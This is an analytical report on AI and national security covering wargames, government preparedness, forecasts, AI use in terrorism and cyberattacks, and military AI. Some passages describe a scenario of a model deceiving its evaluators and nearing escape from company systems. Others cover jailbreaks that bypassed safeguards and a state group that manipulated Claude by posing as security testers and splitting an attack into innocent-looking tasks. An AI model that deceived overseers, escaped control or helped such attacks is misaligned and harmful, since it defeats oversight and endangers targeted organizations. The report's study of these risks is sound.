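People who run exercises tend to want more preparation afterwards. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended more wargames and more AI expertise in government. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from CIGI, a Canadian think tank that held a one-day exercise with the Privy Council Office in 2025, urged governments to act immediately. This advice may well be right, but it mainly shows what the organizers think.

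### Games about races and war

The game Intelligence Rising simulates a longer contest to develop extremely powerful AI. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team decides how to invest in AI research and chooses up to two policy actions, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out what happens.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In these games, government policy was usually slow and reactive. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams commonly stole each other's models or research secrets.

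In these games, races often ended with American and Chinese blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. The prospect of an attack apparently didn't keep states in the games from racing, though supporters of deterrence by sabotage hope it would.

Players sometimes agreed to slow down and focus on safety, usually because a government had forced companies to cooperate. Even then, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. But games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

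The game's rules probably account for part of the finding about slow governments, because teams invest in AI every turn but get only two policy actions. The paper's reflections come from three people who helped design the game and ran it, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly students, researchers, think tank staff and others interested in AI, and none of the named categories of client was a government agency. These limits, most of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, make the games better evidence of how a race can go wrong than of how often it would.

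Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran something closer to an experiment in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised the president during a simulated confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The paper also compares the participants with language models.

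1. Each team recommended how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied at random how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained.
2. Whatever the team had advised, the president used the weapon. It misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia.
3. Each team then planned a response to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, again at random.

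China's behaviour had a detectable effect on what teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This fits Lushenko's warning that officers can approve AI weapons without trusting them. With only 48 teams, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of either accuracy or training.

After an American AI weapon malfunctioned and hurt people, teams that had acted aggressively in the opening round had a 94% chance of doing so again. Teams that had tried to calm things down had a 65% chance of acting aggressively, plus or minus about 15 points. During a military standoff, an accident may give officials a new crisis with their rival instead of teaching them to be careful, as accidents are supposed to do.

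Breaking Defense reported on a US Army tabletop exercise, set in 2027, in which an enemy's AI repeatedly attacked Army networks and adapted to the defences, arguably faster than people could keep up. Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies took part. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, afterwards raised the possibility of "a different risk appetite" about human involvement during a conflict. This suggests that the Army could loosen the limits on its own AI if an enemy clearly used AI in war.

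### Which gaps the government has filled

In their 2024 study of American preparedness, Wasil and colleagues used written emergency scenarios instead of players. At each step, they asked whether the government could detect the danger and respond.

Their loss-of-control scenario begins with a company whose AI makes its research two to three times faster. The next model makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest the new model can nearly deceive its overseers and may soon be able to break out of the company's systems, but it behaves helpfully, and evaluators wouldn't be able to tell if it were lying. The company keeps using it because it fears a less careful competitor would overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. Officials have heard of loss of control and don't dismiss it, but they prioritize misuse and China.

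That last detail has held up well. The orders of June 2026 deal mostly with hacking, foreign theft and faster adoption.

The study's other scenarios cover biological misuse and the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Stolen weights would be especially hard to deal with because the government could no longer rely on the developer to switch the model off. The study makes ten recommendations, and the table covers the main domestic gaps they address.

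| Gap in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No inspectors inside AI companies and no regular interviews with staff | Partly filled: the NSA can review covered models if developers agree, and signatories of the September accord are to hire outside auditors |
| No unit for AI emergencies | Partly filled: a presidential task force has existed since October |
| No response plans for particular AI emergencies | Mostly open: CISA published a voluntary playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents |
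| No regular drills | Partly filled: CISA ran two exercises with companies in 2024, and the Army has run its own |
| Weak protection of model weights | Partly filled: the June memorandum includes measures against foreign theft |
| Too little expertise in government | Open, according to many of IST's respondents |
| Unclear responsibilities | Partly filled: the June orders give agencies specific tasks, but powers over companies remain scattered |

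The government has done the most about theft and cyberattacks and the least about loss of control. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where experts and two members of Congress were still discussing how the government could prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Wasil and colleagues had studied similar dangers two years earlier.

One proposal would make companies report trouble before it became an emergency. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, modelled it on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It has three stages:

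1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't endanger national security. It might claim, for instance, that the model can't help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws.
2. Anything that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident. The developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
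3. The agency investigates with extensive access to the model. It can then require all relevant developers, and not only the one that had the incident, to improve their security.

Ortega's definition of an incident is clever because it includes near misses. Agencies wouldn't have to wait for a clear attack or agree on how much AI had contributed to one. One weakness is that the proposal covers only models the public can already use, which excludes a model that escaped during a company's own testing. Ortega notes, though, that developers could in principle write the same document for internal use.

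Congress has not created such a regime. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law doesn't let the state's emergency office order every developer to fix the flaw behind an incident. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its rules come closer to Ortega's proposal because the European Commission can demand changes to a model, though, as in California, no security agency runs the system.

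### Forecasts with dates

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) makes the boldest prediction of state involvement. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials began to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The companies would then join a government-led effort more or less voluntarily, and the leading researchers would move to a secure site.

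Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a month-by-month story rather than a set of firm predictions. They thought events could easily move faster or slower, so a missed date is only weak evidence against it.

Barnett (2023) published *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. He thought stories about AI disaster wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger, and he expected substantial regulation by default, though not always thoughtful regulation. One reader, JWS, agreed and thought people in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community had missed this because many of them had a low opinion of government.

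| Claim | Due | Score in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner: Washington grows alarmed and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Mostly right |
| Aschenbrenner: some form of government AGI project | 2027–28 | Not yet due, and has not happened |
| *AI 2027*: China starts bringing its AI research under central state control | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company, but integration is slow | Late 2026 | Right, but about a year late |
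| *AI 2027*: military and intelligence staff join that company's security team after a Chinese theft | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*: a joint committee of officials and company leaders oversees the company | October 2027 | Not yet due |
| Barnett: society responds seriously, with substantial regulation | No fixed date | Half right |

The debate Aschenbrenner forecast began early. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and in his order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission applies AI to scientific research, and private companies still own and run the leading efforts to build general-purpose AI. The review in the June 2026 order is voluntary and happens shortly before release, so it is a much weaker measure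 than moving researchers to a secure site.

*AI 2027* underestimated how quickly the Pentagon would start working with AI companies. By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The story's most important government decisions all fall in 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

Barnett was right that officials would pay attention. But the order he cited lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The European Union and California passed binding laws, while American federal policy in 2026 still relied heavily on voluntary measures. Federal action increased again when AI's dangers became more visible, with the June order and the September accord, so Barnett's general idea looks more plausible now than in early 2025.

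None of these writers made a terrorist attack the main trigger. Aschenbrenner expected officials to react to rapid progress and a race with China. In *AI 2027*, officials react to a theft and later to a leaked memo about an unsafe model. Barnett thought that increasingly capable AI would itself alarm people. The writers have done well on this point so far, because the American measures of June 2026 followed a demonstration of what a model could do.

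Barnett's warning about poorly designed rules has also held up, since June's export controls on foreigners ended up cutting off everyone.

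## The record of AI in terrorism and cyberattacks

By December 2026 hackers were clearly using AI, and the British prime minister had publicly confirmed an AI-enabled attack on a government department. There was much less evidence of its use in terrorism. Investigators found that the bombers in two American attacks had consulted a chatbot, but each man might well have carried out his attack without one. No biological attack was publicly known to have involved AI.

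### Two American bombings

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself as he blew up a rented Tesla truck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries, and the FBI said the case appeared to be a suicide, according to Information Age.

Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT practical questions while preparing the explosion. The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game changer" and the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device, CBS News reported. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. As a special forces soldier, Livelsberger hardly needed ChatGPT to teach him about explosives, though it probably saved him some searching.

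The police shared what they had learned with other law enforcement agencies, as MPR News (2025) reported. McMahill said he wasn't aware of any government system that could have flagged the questions, according to Tom's Hardware. The explosion doesn't seem to have prompted any new federal rule for chatbots.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four bystanders. He believed that people should not be born without their consent. The Justice Department called the bombing a terror attack in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors said records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives.

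They also said Bartkus had a human accomplice, Daniel Park, who shipped him large quantities of a chemical used to make explosives. According to the Long Beach Post, Park stayed at Bartkus's house for about two weeks, and the two men ran experiments in the garage. If that is right, Park contributed far more than the chatbot did. Prosecutors charged Park over the chemicals, and he died in custody weeks later (Straight Arrow News' *Fertility clinic bombing suspect dies in federal custody*), so no jury weighed the evidence, including the evidence about AI.

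Officials accepted that both men had used AI but never claimed that the bombings depended on it, so neither is a clear case of AI use in the full sense. No plot from 2026 seems to offer better public evidence. In March of that year, the terrorism researcher Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, still placed terrorist attacks with AI-enabled weapons in the future, expecting them within the next few years.

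### Propaganda and encouragement

Extremists have used AI more openly for propaganda. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. AI made the videos cheaper to produce, but the group had made slick propaganda with human staff a decade earlier, and nobody has shown that the new videos increased recruitment.

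Chatbots that encourage violence are a newer problem. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion that encouraged him. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Chail was seriously mentally ill and had formed the idea before he began using the chatbot, so it is hard to say how much difference it made.

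Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has worried about cases like this for years. According to a summary by OODA Loop, he feared that chatbots could persuade vulnerable people to launch attacks, and he wanted developers to consider how terrorists might use their products when designing them. In 2024 he described talking to a chatbot that posed as an Islamic State leader and tried to recruit him. A person who did that would be committing a crime, but no person had written the chatbot's words. Hall later recommended that ministers consider a new offence of making or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred. This would be a narrow restraint that would hardly affect the companies building frontier models.

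### Biological weapons

Most of the alarm about AI and terrorism concerns biology, where there has been at least one good experiment. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use the internet and that summer's leading AI models, while the others had only the internet. Active Site published the results in February 2026.

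The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 others (6.6%) did. These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. A rough calculation puts the AI group's success rate between about a fifth of the other group's and nearly three times it, with 95% confidence.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A combined estimate put the AI group's chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped the beginners a little, but it did not give them the skills of virologists.

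These results are surprising given how well AI models do on written tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The most likely explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people don't get from reading an answer. This would also help explain Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons.

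AI companies had tightened their safeguards before the trial's results came out. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. The trial doesn't show that these precautions were mistaken, because a company deciding whether to release a model to millions of people can't wait most of a year for a study.

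The models have also improved since then. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, which tested novices using older models. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

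In all these decisions, the company set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether its model had crossed it. These decisions count as restraint because the safeguards are costly and sometimes block legitimate scientists, but no security agency ordered them. The American government concentrated on defence. For instance, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that institutions with federal research funding should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

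### The two testing institutes

Governments test models themselves, mainly through two small bodies. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both dropped "safety" from their names and now concentrate heavily on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons.

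Their testing has led to changes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

In December 2025, the British institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time experts needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

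Testing by agreement works only with developers who want to cooperate. In September 2025, CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models without an agreement, since it could download them. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But CAISI couldn't make DeepSeek fix anything, which became a practical problem a year later.

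### Hacking by a state

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack roughly 30 organizations. The hackers pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and some of the passwords the model listed as stolen didn't work.

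This was probably the first well-documented case of AI carrying out most of an espionage campaign. But the account came from the developer, which sells AI for cyber defence, and outside researchers complained that it had published too little for them to check its claims. Ukraine's cyber agency had also warned that summer that Russia was using AI to direct some of its cyberattacks, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

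Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts, told the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The American government was in a poor position to do more. By November 2025, CISA had lost more than a third of its staff to layoffs and buyouts that year, and Congress had let legal protections for companies that share information about threats lapse (Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025)). The government had made the staff cuts for reasons unrelated to AI-enabled hacking, but they left officials who took it seriously with fewer people to deal with it.

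The mood was very different by the following summer, after Mythos. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued a joint warning that frontier models would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They gave business leaders five pieces of practical advice:

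1. Connect fewer systems to the internet.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Replace systems that their makers no longer support.
4. Limit who can get into critical systems.
5. Rehearse for a breach.

The agencies admitted that none of this was new. They also told defenders to adopt AI themselves. Their only demand that applied to AI developers was a general one, that products be secure by design. This was sensible advice from agencies whose job is to protect networks, but they treated the progress of frontier AI as something no one could control.

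### ARTEX

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that uses several AI agents to break into computer networks. Its developer had presented it as a way for organizations to test their own security. The tool connects to AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and has no model of its own.

According to the FBI, hackers had used the open-source AI tool ARTEX since at least August against banks, hospitals, energy companies, governments and others. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target (ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026)). In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people. The tool also let people with little technical skill run several complicated attacks at once. Anthropic's 2025 case involved a capable state group, so amateurs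 could do something similar about a year later.

News reports disagreed about how much damage ARTEX had done. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) said an attack on customers of one backup service had given hackers access to more than 2,250 organizations' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explained that this was the number of systems the hackers had tried to sign in to, not the number they had breached. It added that the FBI had not named any specific hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

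The developer took the original version offline in October, but copies were already circulating. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, because they were cheap and capable and showed no obvious safeguards when users described their work as security testing. CAISI's tests had suggested roughly the same a year earlier. Other attackers stole the digital keys that let customers use commercial AI models, then used those models to search for more keys.

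If American developers had released nothing more powerful in 2026, most of the ARTEX attackers whose activity the FBI examined could have carried on as before. An official who reads the alert could reasonably conclude that China has to be part of any agreement on restraint, or that limits on American companies would do little about this threat, which is the easier conclusion to act on.

The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December. It called ARTEX one example of a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks" and said AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting governments and law enforcement agencies since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the bureau announced no arrests or charges and named no culprits. The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools across federal,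 state and local government and critical infrastructure.

Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI now wants organizations to let software revoke stolen passwords and isolate infected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards. A person who needs an hour to approve each step can't keep up with an attack that takes three hours. That is a good reason for the change, but it also means automated attacks are encouraging defenders to let software act without prior human approval. Much the same thing happened in the Army's exercise against an imaginary enemy.

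The events of November also showed how easily people can blame AI for the wrong things. Within days of the first FBI alert, banks, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic and an NSA network all had serious problems. An FBI official told ABC News that none of these appeared to be connected to ARTEX, and officials attributed most of them to ordinary technical faults.

### Britain's benefits system

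The clearest hostile use of AI so far came in the last week of November 2026, when hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. The department took several online services down as a precaution. Payments continued, but some services were still offline a week later.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the government was "confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" when hackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). He based this on the speed and nature of the hackers' activity (LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*). The government had not named the attackers or the AI tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned that the government's assessment was not a finished forensic finding.

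It is harder to say whether the attack depended on AI to a material degree. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that the attackers in this wider wave were exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. AI had changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. Those changes seem material enough, since an attack that once took a skilled team a week is a greater threat when anyone can run it overnight. But a sceptic could fairly reply that the department would have been safe if it had fixed its known weaknesses.

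The government reacted within days. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an outside review of the department's systems and a rapid check of cyber defences across government, all of them defensive measures. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which his predecessor's government had introduced in Parliament a year earlier.

The rest of his response was about AI itself. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. He hopes to reach this "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. So far it is only a proposal for restraint, and no one has made any concessions.

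Burnham's argument also went well beyond the attack. He read to the committee from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. A hack of a benefits website provides almost no evidence about whether people will lose control of such systems. But he used the attention it brought to talk about loss of control, and so far this seems to have worked politically. An event can evidently draw leaders' attention to a danger even when it is weak evidence for that danger. This fits Kingdon's theory, since advocates of AI safety already had proposals ready.

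### Warnings from the NSA and MI6

On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had privately told the US government about newly discovered weaknesses in encryption systems now in use. It called this, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. An official declined to say which companies had made the discoveries, and it wasn't clear how serious the weaknesses were (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

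The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director said in a joint statement that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* said the agencies appeared to contradict each other. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam thought they were answering different questions, because spies can steal encrypted data now and read it years later, when better methods exist. He is probably right, but a busy executive reading both statements could easily have relied on the calmer one.

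No one is known to have used these discoveries in an attack, so they are not a case of clear use. But agencies did act on a private warning from developers before any known attack. The government already had a programme to speed up the change, under a June 2026 executive order on encryption (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)), so the warning mostly accelerated existing work. The measures were again defensive, and the joint statement did not suggest that companies should stop building models that can break codes.

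Three days later Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar. She said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, including chemical, biological and autonomous weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure (Los Angeles Times' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026)). She also warned that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could oversee it.

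The MI6 chief went further than the American agencies. She asked developers to let independent testers examine their models before release, including models that anyone can download. She wanted Britain to cooperate with China on crisis hotlines, incident reports and safety testing (IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026)). She also said AI companies' promises to keep humans supervising their systems needed "to be made concrete" (LBC's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*).

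Metreweli, the serving chief of MI6, asked for limits on AI in the same speech in which she called her agency an early adopter of it. Her request is evidence against the view that security agencies only ever want more AI. But she was supporting a policy that her prime minister had announced five days earlier, and MI6 has no power over AI companies.

She also said that the AI Security Institute has a budget of £80 million a year, while companies around the world spend about $2 trillion a year on AI (Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026)). The comparison is a little unfair, since testing a model costs far less than building data centres. But a government that thought catastrophe was a real possibility could afford to spend several times as much on the institute, and a budget increase would be a better sign of its priorities than a speech.

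### Warnings and actions

The table shows what governments did after each event, leaving out intrusions that AI agents carried out without anyone intending them to.

| Event | Who vouched for AI's role | What governments did | Kind of response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Police | Shared information among police forces | Warning |
| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | Prosecutors | Charged the alleged supplier of chemicals | Prosecution unrelated to AI |
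| Chinese espionage campaign, November 2025 | The developer | Little in public; the developer closed the accounts | Access limit, by a company |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | The FBI | Published alerts and helped victims | Warning and defence |
| Attack on British benefits services, November 2026 | The prime minister | Ordered reviews, created a cabinet committee, proposed an international agreement | Defence, with restraint proposed |
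| Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026 | The NSA | Told sensitive networks to upgrade faster | Defence |

Security agencies have published a lot of good advice, but publishing it takes little effort, and the organizations that need to patch their systems may ignore it. Authorities announced no arrests over ARTEX in the three weeks after the first alert, but that is too short a time to mean much. Hacking is already a crime, so new offences would add little. The harder problem is finding the hackers and getting them out of countries that won't hand them over.

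Companies imposed most of the restrictions on what people could do with AI. Anthropic limited Mythos and closed the hackers' accounts. Early access to new models under the June order is voluntary, so the main government restriction was that month's short-lived export controls.

The British case is the best test so far of whether clear use of AI leads to action. It supports the first half of the prediction, though the attack happened only days ago. November 2027, when the summit is due, would be a reasonable time to judge the response.

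### Is the terrorist threat overstated?

Sceptics have a decent case. Terrorists are conservative about weapons, according to the CSIS study, and the two bombers who used chatbots seem to have gained little from them. In the best experiment on biology, AI gave novices no clear benefit. The United States has overspent on unlikely kinds of terrorism before, and agencies that focus on chatbots may neglect the chemicals and guns that kill people.

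Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects AI to make fairly small attacks easier, for instance by letting a drone choose its own target. He thinks sceptics and alarmists are both focused on the wrong kinds of attack. Armies hesitate to use such weapons because the weapons make mistakes, but a group that wants to kill people in a crowd can tolerate many mistakes. The group also doesn't need a frontier model, because free models that run on simple devices are good enough. Fishman discloses that his company sells safety services to AI developers, so he benefits if people take the threat seriously, but his argument doesn't rely on readers trusting him.

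He also thinks the lack of such attacks so far proves little. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was making so little use of social media, and three years later the group was using it in earnest. Hacking with AI spread from a state group to amateurs in less than three years. But software is much easier to copy than a weapon, so the use of AI in terrorism may well take longer to spread.

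The best reply to the sceptics is that if agencies wait until an AI-enabled terrorist attack is beyond dispute, some people will have to die before they act. Several attacks might happen before anybody recognized AI's part in them, just as the Matsumoto sarin attack was mistaken for an accident. But the same argument applies equally well to any danger somebody can imagine, and agencies can't prepare for all of them.

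Screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching old software and protecting crowded places against drones would all be worth doing even if the sceptics turned out to be right. It would also be worth agreeing on how investigators should record a suspect's use of AI, because otherwise the argument about how much it contributes will go on indefinitely. Strict limits on frontier models would be much more burdensome and might achieve little against terrorists who use free models, so they would need a different justification, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

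Fishman draws a similar line. He would restrict how people use models but not how companies train them, because he considers falling behind geopolitical rivals a greater danger than terrorists with AI. He wants Congress to make explicit that deliberately adapting a model to help commit violence is evidence of premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist group counts as material support. He also wants the companies that host free models to watch for abuse.

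## The record of AI in military operations

Armed forces have used AI much more openly than terrorists have. Court filings in June 2026 showed that the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok, xAI's model, in its war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the targeting system that included Grok had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon's leaders have mostly asked for more AI, faster, though they should have been among the first to ask for limits if clear use makes security agencies want them.

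### Maven, a commission and the chip controls

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to bring AI into military intelligence. Its first job was to find people and vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google employees protested against their company's part in the project, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew its contract. Other companies took over the work, so Google's withdrawal didn't delay the Pentagon for long. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps officers choose targets. The system ran Grok during the Iran war.

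Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work as vice chairman. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. The commissioners wanted the United States to promise publicly that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China to break it. Although they took some of AI's dangers seriously, they concluded that the country should move faster on AI.

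In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China could use the chips to design weapons and run mass surveillance. This is another case of action before clear use, since officials didn't wait for China to use AI in a war. The controls limit a rival but not American developers, so they are closer to competition than to restraint. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but the decision is odd given that officials had described such chips as a military danger.

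### What armies have done with AI

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian engineers responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone over the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is good evidence that AI can matter in war without anything close to a frontier model.

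In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it was needed to counter the size of China's armed forces.

The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, the people approving strikes had little chance to catch mistakes.

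In February 2026, news organizations reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader. What Claude did there is unclear. The Iran war is a better case because the Pentagon has acknowledged using AI and described the scale of its use. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, although many officers would have been working at once. It's hard to say how much slower the campaign would have been without AI, since American forces also struck very quickly at the start of their earlier wars with Iraq.

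An American strike during the Iran war hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The report does not link the strike to AI. If the Pentagon's investigation were to find such a link, officials' response would show whether they react to visible harm from their own systems as strongly as to a rival's progress.

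### How the American rules changed

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, keeping these requirements and adding its ethical principles for AI.

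The directive's word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and so are its definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

In October 2024, President Biden issued a broader memorandum directing security agencies to adopt AI quickly. An accompanying framework listed things they must never do with it. The Department of War's (2026) strategy of 9 January and the White House memorandum of 5 June took a different approach.

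| Subject | October 2024 memorandum and framework | January 2026 strategy | June 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden uses | A specific list, including tracking people only because they exercised constitutional rights | No list; models must be free of supplier limits on lawful military use | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| Nuclear weapons | A human must stay in the loop for the president's decisions on their use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
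| Testing | Required for high-impact uses | Officials must remove "blockers" in testing and certification | Agencies must submit standard test methods within 120 days |
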